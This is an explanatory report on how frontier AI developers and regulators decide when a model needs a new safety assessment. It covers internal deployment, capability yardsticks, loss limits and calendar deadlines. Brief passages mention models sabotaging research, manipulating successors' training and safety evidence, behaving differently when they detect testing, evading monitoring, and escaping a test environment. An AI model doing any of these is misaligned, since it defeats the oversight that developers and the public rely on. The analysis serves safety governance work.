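### "Large-scale", "fully autonomous" and "significant"

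Anthropic's rule automatically covers models used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This is the firmest part of the rule, but the policy doesn't define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous".

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow. Although this is large-scale research, OpenAI gave it as an example of the research stage, which it separates from internal deployment. If Anthropic drew the same distinction, it could run 10,000 agents in an isolated environment without "deploying" them, so the automatic rule wouldn't apply.

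Autonomy is harder to judge. Suppose Larkfield has 300 copies of Lark 4.1 improve its training code overnight, and each makes 40 changes. An engineer who spends two minutes on each change can review 240 of the 12,000 in an eight-hour day, or 2%. Larkfield could say that the work isn't fully autonomous because a person reviews it, but a critic could reply that nobody looks at 98% of the changes.

Anthropic's February report gives two reference cases, though it doesn't use them to define this rule. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if people were heavily involved in reviewing a model's work and the model couldn't reliably do complex technical tasks. It would consider sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, much like senior employees. Real use can fall between these cases. In February, Anthropic was already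 using Opus 4.6 both with and without human operators, though it judged the model far from able to fully automate research.

The word "research" is also ambiguous. A model that designs experiments is doing research, but it's less clear whether the word covers a model that writes training data or repairs the computers on which experiments run. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers both research scientists and research engineers, which suggests a broad reading, but the scope rule doesn't specify one.

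An agent can also be significant because of what it is permitted to do, as well as how capable it is. Larkfield might have a single, fairly weak agent that can approve changes to the company's safety tests. The agent doesn't advance the capability frontier, so it wouldn't match OpenAI's example of a covered internal agent. But a mistake by this agent could do more harm than one by a much stronger model that only answers questions about the office calendar.

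Larkfield could replace all three words with things it can count. It might require a new assessment before agents run for more than 10,000 hours in any week, or before any agent can change training code or safety tests without a person's approval. With 300 agents working ten hours a night, it would reach 21,000 hours a week, passing the first limit. The approval rule would apply even to the single weak agent. The 10,000-hour figure is invented, and a developer would need to revise it as agents became faster. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development activities, and similar logs would show when Larkfield passed either limit.

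### The same model under new conditions

A model can become more dangerous after a change in who can use it or what it can do, even if its weights stay the same. OpenAI's framework covers a significant change in deployment conditions that makes an existing report on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features.

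Whether an old report still applies depends on the claims in it. OpenAI lists several claims a developer might use to show that a model is safe enough, and different changes undermine different claims.

| Change | A claim it could undermine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the weights | Monitoring will catch misuse | People can run the model on their own computers |
| Enabling fine-tuning | The model reliably refuses harmful requests | Customers may train it to comply |
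| Adding a web browser | The model has no way to carry out a harmful action | It can now act on other systems |
| Opening a partner program to everyone | Only trustworthy people have access | Nobody has vetted the new users |
| Running thousands of copies together | The model can't complete a harmful task alone | The copies can divide the work |

Unlike the other changes, releasing weights is something a developer can't undo. If Larkfield gives Lark 4 a browser and discovers a problem, it can take the browser away, but it can't get the weights back once people have downloaded them. The assessment therefore has to come before the release, as it did with OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

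SB 53 requires a public report for new or "substantially modified" frontier models, which leaves a gap when a developer changes how it deploys an existing one. If a developer sold access to a model for a year and then published its weights, it arguably wouldn't owe another report, because the model would be neither new nor substantially modified. Arguably, it also wouldn't owe one for giving the model a browser, unless "modified version" includes the tools around a model.

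Anthropic doesn't list changes to safeguards as reasons for a separate analysis. Instead, it promises to keep the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, or to track and report noteworthy departures from them, usually in a later report. It also promises to try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. These promises would cover switching off a filter, but the public might not hear about it for months.

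OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a more useful idea. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they "may no longer hold". A developer that writes those conditions as events has a list of triggers for reassessing that model. For example, Larkfield's March assessment of Lark 4 could have relied on three facts: only vetted customers had access, nobody could fine-tune the model, and it had no browser. If any of these changed, Larkfield would need to review the claims it affected.

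### Cost, secrecy and research freedom

Internal use deserves attention partly because of the access it can give a model. 日本時事新聞 reports that when an OpenAI model leaves isolation, it can gain access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Anthropic worries that models used widely inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. An assessment just before public release could then rely on tests that an unsafe model had helped to write.

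Companies also tend to use models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and its other frontier models. A rule that applies only from release therefore doesn't cover the period when the fewest people outside the company know the model exists.

Covering this period takes money and time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and reported great expense and delay in securing its research environments. But most of this burden came from containing and monitoring models, not from deciding which ones need an assessment. A developer also doesn't have to run every test on every exploratory version. It could screen them all and run the slower tests only on those that leave isolation or run at large scale.

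Secrecy is a more serious objection. If a developer publishes an analysis of an unreleased model, competitors learn how far ahead it is, and thieves learn that there is something worth stealing. To address this, California has developers send confidential summaries to the state. Anthropic wrote publicly about Model 2 under a name that revealed little. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first skeptical of such reports but concluded that Anthropic's revealed a lot that the company didn't have to disclose. A company can publish that it did an internal assessment, and when, while keeping the model's size and methods secret, but readers then have to trust someone else's judgment of the results.

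The hardest objection to answer is that counting internal use as deployment would restrict research, because testing a model means running it. If Larkfield had to finish an assessment before anyone could use a new checkpoint, it could never start the assessment. Safety researchers also need to study models that would be unsafe to release. Anthropic's February report, for example, includes an alignment assessment of a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. A rule that treated every such version as a product would discourage this work.

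A rule could use isolation to separate research from other internal use. Researchers could run a new model freely in an isolated environment, but the company would have to assess the model before anyone used it on the company's ordinary systems. Under this rule, Larkfield would have needed to assess Lark 4.1 before its engineers began their six weeks of use.

But the July incident began in a test environment meant to keep the model off the internet, so isolation can't exempt research from every check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) has since proposed an earlier trigger, under which developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Before each run, the developer would have to explain what could go wrong and why its safeguards would hold, including what would happen if the model got out.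 It wouldn't have to do a full assessment of every checkpoint.

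## How much more capable a model must be to need reassessment

Developers improve their models so often that few would repeat weeks of expert testing for every small gain. Anthropic and OpenAI both have reassessment triggers that depend on how much more capable a model has become. To apply one, a reviewer needs a way to measure the gain, a reference model to compare against, and a cutoff for how large a gain requires reassessment.

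### From "notably" to "significantly"

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through one. A model qualified if it showed a gain on automated tests, in areas relevant to the policy's risks, worth at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted fine-tuning and elicitation improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of them. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment of a model that met neither condition.

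Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) doesn't set a numerical threshold for reassessment. A new release now needs its own analysis if Anthropic judges it "significantly more capable" than the models it has already analyzed. Anthropic refined its approach to these analyses in May 2026 but still didn't specify how large a gain is significant or which tests should measure it.

The lack of a numeric threshold matters less than it would have in 2025, because Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports on a schedule. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows threefold in six months, so a scheduled report should usually arrive before a fourfold gain. The meaning of "significantly" matters most when a model's capabilities jump suddenly. If Anthropic released such a model a week after a report's coverage date, the public might wait months for an analysis unless Anthropic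 judged the jump significant.

### How to measure effective compute

Effective compute converts a test score into an amount of training compute. Suppose Larkfield trains several models of different sizes with the same methods and plots their scores on a cybersecurity test against the compute it used. The resulting curve, f(C), gives the score that these baseline methods reach with compute C. To find a new model's effective compute, Larkfield reads the curve in reverse, starting from the model's score and finding the compute that the baseline methods would have needed to match it. The gain over a reference model is:

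K = f⁻¹(new model's score) ÷ f⁻¹(reference model's score)

Say the reference model scores 50%, which corresponds to 10^25 operations on the curve, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points. A new model that scores 56% has an effective compute of 10^25.6 operations, or about 4 × 10^25. K is therefore 4, and the model just meets Anthropic's old trigger.

This calculation is sensitive to small errors. On a test with 2,000 questions, chance can shift the measured gap between two models by about 3 points either way. The true gain could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 9 points, which puts K between 2 and 8. Larkfield would need more than 70,000 questions to narrow that range to roughly 3.5 to 4.5.

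Larkfield also has to extend the curve beyond its data, because a new frontier model usually scores higher than anything the baseline methods have produced. If Larkfield assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points instead of 10, the same score of 56% gives a K of 3.2, and if it assumes 8 points, K is 5.6. Unless Larkfield fixes the curve in advance, two reviewers could agree on both scores and still disagree about whether the model meets the trigger.

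Anthropic acknowledged in version 2.2 that how to measure effective compute was "an open research question" and that it might replace the metric. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. A combined measure can hide a large gain in one area. If a model gains eightfold in coding but only 1.5-fold in biology, and the two count equally, the combined gain is about 3.5-fold. That is below the fourfold trigger, so no assessment would be due, even though the gain in coding, a skill that matters for cyberattacks, was twice the trigger. Larkfield could avoid this by applying the trigger to each risk separately.

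The old definition also left unclear whether improvements made after pretraining counted. Anthropic defined a gain in effective compute as an improvement "from a pretrained model", but Larkfield improved Lark 4.1 after pretraining, with reinforcement learning and distillation. One reviewer might conclude that the model had gained no effective compute, while another might argue that the trigger referred to performance on automated tests, regardless of how the model improved. On the first reading, two months of reinforcement learning could improve a model by any amount without triggering an assessment, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer stepped in.

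### How often a fourfold trigger fires

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes ln 4 ÷ ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months, to grow fourfold. At threefold growth a year, it takes 15 months. At 81-fold growth a year, the doubled rate of progress in Anthropic's example for automated research, it takes less than four months. A trigger tied to capability therefore requires more frequent reassessments when progress is faster.

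Under version 2.2, the six-month limit would usually have come before the fourfold trigger, because effective compute has to grow more than 16-fold a year to quadruple within six months. The fourfold trigger was a backup for unusually fast progress or a single large jump.

Whether fourfold is a sensible step depends on how close the last model came to being dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a danger threshold. With that buffer, a model that had gained fourfold could still gain 1.5-fold before it reached the threshold. At ninefold growth a year, that would take about two months, which is longer than the month or so that version 2.2 of the policy ideally allowed for testing and a decision. But Anthropic had dropped the buffer in 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to set a precise one, and after that nothing in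 the policy ensured that a fourfold step was small enough.

Suppose testers conclude that Lark 4 is safe but that a model twice as capable might not be. A fourfold trigger would let Larkfield go well past that point before it had to test again. A footnote in Version 2.2 partly dealt with this. If a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. Larkfield could turn this option into a rule by requiring every full assessment to estimate the remaining margin and set the next trigger at no more than half of it. The estimate would be rough, but reviewers could at least check the date and size of the next step.

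### Which earlier model to compare with

Small updates can add up to a large gain. Suppose Larkfield fully assesses Lark 4 and then releases three updates, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before.

| Update | Gain over the last released model | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| Second | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| Third | 1.6× | 4.1× |

Larkfield's third update meets the fourfold trigger if each update is compared with the last model Larkfield assessed. If the comparison is with the last model it released, none of the updates meet the trigger, and Larkfield could keep releasing updates for years without a new assessment.

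Version 2.2 avoided this problem by comparing each new model with the last comprehensively assessed one. Version 3.4 may not avoid it, because it compares a new model with those whose risks Anthropic has analyzed in "a prior Risk Report, System Card, or other public artifact" and doesn't specify how thorough the analysis has to be. If Larkfield had the same rule and published a two-page risk analysis with each update, each analysis would raise the reference point. The third update would be only 1.6 times as capable as the second, and Larkfield might never examine it more closely. If Larkfield published nothing about the first two updates, it would have to compare the third with Lark 4, and the 4.1-fold gain would be much harder to dismiss.

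Anthropic's rule, when triggered, requires only a published analysis, so a company that already publishes one with every release may be meeting the rule's aim. But a thin analysis raises the reference point as much as a thorough one does. The EU Code avoids this problem by normally accepting only a fully assessed model as a safe reference.

The phrase "more capable than all models" is also unclear when applied to a specialized model. Larkfield might release a small model for biologists that is worse than Lark 4 at almost everything but much better at designing proteins. An overall score would put it below Lark 4, so Larkfield might never analyze its biological risks. The comparison should use the strongest earlier model in each area of risk, which may be a different model for each area.

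The reference model's score can also change. Suppose Lark 4 scored 50% in March but scores 54% with the tools available in July, while Lark 4.1 scores 57% with those tools. Training accounts for 3 points of improvement, but the July product scores 7 points higher than the one Larkfield assessed. The 7-point difference is more useful for a reassessment trigger because the March conclusion depended on the March score. Larkfield should still keep Lark 4's weights and retest it, since retesting would also show that the old model had become more capable with new tools and might need its own new assessment. Version 2.2 allowed for this by applying its preliminary tests to "both new and existing models, as needed".

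### OpenAI's circular trigger and how screening can help

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers to "unexpectedly significant increases in capability." This criterion is circular if OpenAI uses it to decide which models to test, because only testing can show that an increase is significant. A developer that expects a small gain would have no reason to test for a large one, and without testing it wouldn't discover that the gain was larger than expected.

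A quick test can show whether a model needs a full assessment. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment, including automated tests, to check whether a model was notably more capable. It ran the comprehensive assessment only if the model was. For that assessment, testers had to map the likely routes to harm, remove safety training that might hide abilities, and consider what a realistic attacker could do with fine-tuning and expert prompts. Automated tests take little enough effort to run on every update, so a developer doesn't have to judge beforehand which updates improved the model.

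The first stage needs a lower cutoff than the trigger. With the 2,000-question test described above, a true fourfold gain could show up as only a twofold one. To catch nearly all fourfold gains, Larkfield would have to send any model with an apparent twofold gain for full assessment. At ninefold growth a year, models would reach that cutoff every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6. Noise in the first-stage test would therefore double the number of full assessments, so it could be worth spending more on a less noisy first-stage test.

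OpenAI could make "unexpectedly" checkable by recording a forecast before each training run. For example, Larkfield might predict that reinforcement learning will raise Lark 4's programming score by 5 to 8 points and leave its biology score unchanged. If programming then rises by 7 points and biology by 6, the biology result is unexpected. Version 2.2 already called for informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation would improve test results before the next round. A large gain should still prompt reassessment even if the developer predicted it, but a badly wrong forecast suggests that the developer understands its model less well than it thought.

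Screening can still miss a dangerous model. Automated questions are a poor measure of whether someone could carry out laboratory work with a model's help, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. To estimate how often the screen misses dangerous models, Larkfield could fully assess a random sample of the updates that passed it, perhaps one in ten. If those assessments kept finding large gains in capability, Larkfield would need to replace the screen.

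### Four possible yardsticks

Companies usually have a reason to make their models look more capable than they are. If a high score triggers a reassessment, they also have a reason to make them look less capable, since a low score means less work. A measure that has proved hard to inflate may still be easy to push down.

| Yardstick | Noise | Saturation | A way to lower the score | What it can miss |
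|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Several points per model | When models have mastered the hardest benchmarks | Leave out benchmarks where the model improved most | A jump in one dangerous skill |
| Task time horizon | Large when few long tasks are available | When models finish the longest tasks | Give the model poor tools or too little time | Dangerous knowledge that takes little time to use |
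| Domain-specific tests | Large in trials with people | Quick for automated tests | Elicit the model's abilities poorly | Threats nobody designed a test for |
| Pretraining loss | Very small on a large dataset | Unknown | Train in a way that worsens the loss but not the model | Everything learned after pretraining |

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assigns each model an ability, A, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(A − D))), which is 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The method uses the values of A, D and s that best fit all the known results. Because all the models and benchmarks are on one scale,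 it can estimate a model's ability from any subset of the benchmarks, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The formula also shows why a test becomes less useful once it is too easy. With a slope of 1, a model's score rises from 50% to 73% when its ability goes from equal to the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it. When its ability goes from four units above to five, the score rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The gain in ability is the same, but in the second case a few mislabeled questions could hide it. The index can keep measuring such gains reliably only if Epoch AI keeps adding harder benchmarks.

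Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025, a score of 154 (confidence interval 151.5 to 158.4). A year later, Epoch AI's highest score was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If effective compute also grew ninefold a year, a fourfold increase in effective compute would correspond to roughly 9 points.

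An interval like Gemini's extends an average of about 3.4 points on either side. If two models each have that much error, and the errors are independent, the gap between them is uncertain by almost 5 points, so an apparent 9-point gain could be anywhere from 4 to 14 points. This is precise enough to detect a large jump, but a 1.6-fold update would add only about 3 points and could easily go undetected. That is another reason to compare each update with the last fully assessed model, since the total gain grows with each update while the error stays about the same.

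Anthropic has used its own version of the index in evaluations under its policy. According to *Epoch AI*, a companion page in the same notes, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic could use it to define "significantly more capable" as a gain of a set number of points. An outside reviewer with access could check the calculation, but the public couldn't. Anthropic would also need a separate rule for sudden gains in a single area.

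#### Task time horizons

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It is easier to interpret than an index score. A model that can complete a day's work without help poses different risks from one that can complete only ten minutes' work, especially if a company lets it work unsupervised. Until early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

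The estimate can be very noisy, because long tasks are expensive to create and time, so tests may include few of them. Suppose only 20 tasks are close to a model's horizon, and its success rate falls by 15 percentage points each time task length doubles. Chance could move the measured success rate by 22 points in either direction, which would change the estimated horizon by about one and a half doublings, or a factor of almost three. A trigger set at one doubling would often fire by accident or fail to fire when it should. Once a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, testers can establish only that its horizon is longer than those tasks.

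The choice of capability measure also affects how often a trigger fires. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If a developer had set a trigger on each measure to fire twice a year at the earlier growth rates, the index trigger would now fire almost four times a year and the time horizon trigger fewer than three.

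#### Tests in a specific domain

Domain-specific tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a simulation in which novices try to carry out the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model would help a real attacker.

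A trial like this needs many people to detect a moderate effect. If 20% of 50 novices succeed without the model and 30% of another 50 succeed with it, the estimated benefit is 10 percentage points, give or take 17, so the model could be helping a great deal or not at all. Comparing two versions of a model is even harder, since the difference between them is probably smaller. Such trials therefore belong in the full assessment, and screening has to rely on automated tests.

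But automated tests can saturate within a few years. One example is MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, though it doesn't specifically test for dangerous abilities. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, while GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. If OpenAI had required a new assessment after a 5-point gain over GPT-4o, no model could legitimately have met that trigger. A developer could guard against this by replacing a test, or treating its trigger as met, once scores reach a preset level such as 85%.

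#### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 0.7 is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

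In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on "perplexity and other measurements", that developers wouldn't cross until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He thought developers should agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them, which amounts to a reassessment trigger based on loss.

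Loss is useful for this purpose because a developer can measure it before post-training begins and average it over so many tokens that there is very little random error. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a simple compute count does not. Kaplan, who responded for Anthropic in December, called loss an excellent research tool and noted that it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered it a good candidate for use as one of several measures.

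But it is hard to choose a cutoff, because the rate of improvement can change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Crossing Pachocki's 0.68-to-0.7 window would take 11 months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one. A developer that set its trigger in 2025 at a drop of 0.04 would have expected almost two years between assessments, but would now need one every three months.

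OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Loss on code suits a company that worries about automated AI research, but it may be a poor measure of progress in biology. Larkfield would need a separate dataset for each kind of risk.

The biggest gap in a reassessment trigger based only on loss is reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect the loss. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan gave the example of GPT-4o and o1, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses were also about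 the same despite a 22-point gap on the index. A trigger based only on loss would have missed that entire gain, and it would miss Lark 4.1 too.

### Disputes over gaming and comparing loss

Developers can also make a model's loss look worse than it should. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagined a model that never writes the letter Z. It might be extremely capable, but it would assign a probability of zero to any token containing Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. They expected auditors to catch anything so crude, but not necessarily subtler versions. For example, a company could train its model to predict several tokens at once, and auditors might be unable to tell whether the company did this to improve the model or to avoid the limit.

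People disagree about how serious this is. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a company could very easily worsen its model's loss without weakening the model. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to a post by Davidmanheim, also thought this would be easy. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately worsening the loss would be trivial but thought most other plausible measures were easier to game. Larsen and colleagues still supported a limit on loss, provided a reasonable third party enforced it, because they expected people to notice the worst abuses and improve the standard.

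Companies would have less reason to game a reassessment trigger than a limit on development, because a company that meets the trigger only has to pay for an assessment, while one that crosses the limit could lose its next product. An auditor could also look for hidden abilities by reading the training code and data, then briefly training the model further to draw out anything the developer had suppressed.

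Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and another's splits it into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.8 and about 0.63. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that it wasn't hard to adjust for this, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would do it. The same adjustment matters within one company if a reference model and its successor split text differently.

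Kaplan's other objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks could carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A loss-based trigger would be milder than a limit, but it would still require developers to reassess models only after better pretraining, not after more reinforcement learning.

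Kaplan therefore wants to track other measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evading monitoring should have its own trigger, because a model could get better at it while its overall score barely changed, and the safeguards in an earlier assessment may depend on monitoring.

Larkfield could require a new assessment if any one of several measures crossed its cutoff. This would miss fewer dangerous models but produce more false alarms. If each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Larkfield could repeat the test that crossed its cutoff before starting a full assessment, as long as the rule said in advance how many repeats it could run and how it would combine the results. Otherwise it could keep testing until it got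 a score that avoided the assessment.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that also depends on how much a model has advanced. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes the proposal as requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training "a new frontier model" before using it for AI research. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Neither wording gives a number for how much stronger the model must be.

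Taken literally, this sets a lower threshold than "significantly more capable", because any advance would count. Anthropic couldn't avoid the wait by dividing a large gain into small ones, as long as each step advanced the frontier. But it would still need to define an advance, because a model that scores one point higher on a noisy index may not be more capable. Like OpenAI, it would also need to specify whose frontier it means.

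A low threshold makes sense for a rule that causes little disruption. Gould and Bostock calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days in one model of AI progress, because researchers would keep using a slightly worse earlier model. If Anthropic applied the wait to a model that hadn't really advanced the frontier, it would lose two weeks' use of a slightly better research tool. An unnecessary full assessment, by contrast, could take up a month of its experts' time. Larkfield could reasonably begin a short wait after any gain larger than the noise in its tests, and save the full assessment for a fourfold gain or for whatever smaller step its last assessment had judged safe.

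## Time limits and events that end an assessment's validity

A model can need a new assessment even if its weights never change, because the old one reflects only the prompts, tools and threats that testers knew about at the time. Someone may later find a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, which, as METR points out, gives people access to a harmful ability the model had all along. Developers also keep improving the software that lets models run code and search the web, and an attack that cost too much last year may be affordable now.

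Triggers based on training compute, a new version or a gain in capability won't apply in these cases unless someone happens to retest the old model. A calendar rule requires retesting whether or not anyone has noticed a change, while an event trigger requires an early assessment when something has visibly gone wrong.

### Anthropic's move from three months to six

The first version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. But the rule applied "during model training and fine-tuning". Read literally, it no longer required evaluations every three months once a model was finished, which is when a time limit matters most. An Anthropic employee later called the wording a drafting error.

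Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had missed the three-month deadline by three days. It said its teams had used the time to improve elicitation, and it judged the risk to be minimal. It also called the definition of the interval ambiguous but did not explain how.

It may be unclear whether the interval runs between the starts of two rounds of testing or between their ends. Suppose Larkfield tests from January 1 to January 25 and again from April 1 to April 28. The start dates are exactly three months apart, but the end dates are three months and three days apart.

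Anthropic doubled the interval between assessments from three months to six because the shorter cycle had left too little time for thorough testing. It had missed a deadline by three days, and the extra time apparently produced better tests, which gives this reason some support. But Anthropic could have kept quick automated tests on the three-month cycle and moved only the slow ones to six months.

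*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticized the new policy for promising only to test models "routinely", and asked for a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The policy did call for a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, but it set no date for the preliminary check that was supposed to detect them.

Since February 2026, the deadline has applied to publishing a Risk Report. The first report came out that month, under a version of the policy that took effect on February 24, and the second came out on August 14. The gap was therefore at most 171 days, within the six-month limit. The third report is due by February 14, 2027.

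Anyone can do this calculation, but it only shows whether Anthropic published on time. Anthropic promises that each report will include test results for every model it covers, but doesn't specify how recent the tests must be. An August report could meet the deadline with February's results for an older model, even though the main reason for a calendar rule is that old results go out of date.

### When the clock starts and what stops it

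The table compares Anthropic's current rule with three others. The EU rule applies to a developer's most capable models on the market.

| Rule | Clock starts | What stops or excuses it | What is due | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Apparently when the last report came out | No exceptions | A published Risk Report | Staff can report it; an outside firm reviews compliance about once a year |
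| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Not specified | Three exceptions | A decision on whether to update the Model Report | A plan to fix it, if OpenAI finds that it broke the EU Code |
| EU Code of Practice | Apparently at the last Model Report or update | Three exceptions | A full risk assessment and an updated report | The AI Office can demand documents |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | At each new version | Retirement of the model or release of a more capable one | A risk assessment, if the version is meaningfully more capable | No interval to miss |

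The Code requires developers to send the AI Office an updated Model Report "at least every six months". OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" its report that often. The difference may be small, because the Code has exceptions too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which closely follows the Code, lists three: a developer can skip the update if nothing relevant about the model has changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

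OpenAI's first exception is broader than the one in METR's draft, which applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have all stayed the same. Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and affordances are what its surroundings let it do, such as use a browser. OpenAI's exception mentions only "material" changes in capabilities. If OpenAI discovered that a model deceived users more often than before, but its capabilities hadn't changed, this wording would let OpenAI skip the scheduled update, though its separate event trigger might still require one.

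The exception for an upcoming release can fail if the release is late. Suppose Larkfield last updated its report on January 1. On July 1 it skips the next update because it plans to release a better model on July 20, but the release is delayed until November. By then, customers have been using the old model for ten months without an updated report. OpenAI's wording would allow this because the company only had to "plan" the release. A better exception would end on the planned release date, so the update would be due as soon as Larkfield missed that date.

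Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, according to the passage METR quotes. It then assesses later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", until it retires the model or releases a more capable one. It also carries out parts of its risk assessment after deployment, but at no set interval, so an unchanged model could go years without a full reassessment. Stopping when a more capable model is released assumes that the most capable model poses the most risk, but an older model may pose more if it has weaker safeguards and millions of people still use it.

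The consequences of missing a deadline depend partly on which document contains it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. OpenAI's six-month check is in its SB 53 framework, so missing one could conceivably lead to a fine. Anthropic's schedule is only in its voluntary policy, so a late Risk Report probably couldn't. Outsiders would notice a late Risk Report, however, but would have no way to know that OpenAI had skipped an internal decision.

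### How frameworks scored on evaluation frequency

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, including evaluation frequency. For full marks, a company had to repeat its evaluations regularly with the best available elicitation, set the frequency by both time and growth in training compute, and explain its choice. One researcher scored this part of each framework, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

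| Company | Score | Timing rule in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 100% | After a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of other improvements |
| Naver | 90% | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Microsoft | 75% | During and after pretraining, before deployment and at least every six months |
| G42 | 50% | Internal reports on test results at least every six months |
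| Magic | 50% | Once a model scores above 50% on a programming benchmark |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | At first release and for meaningfully improved versions |
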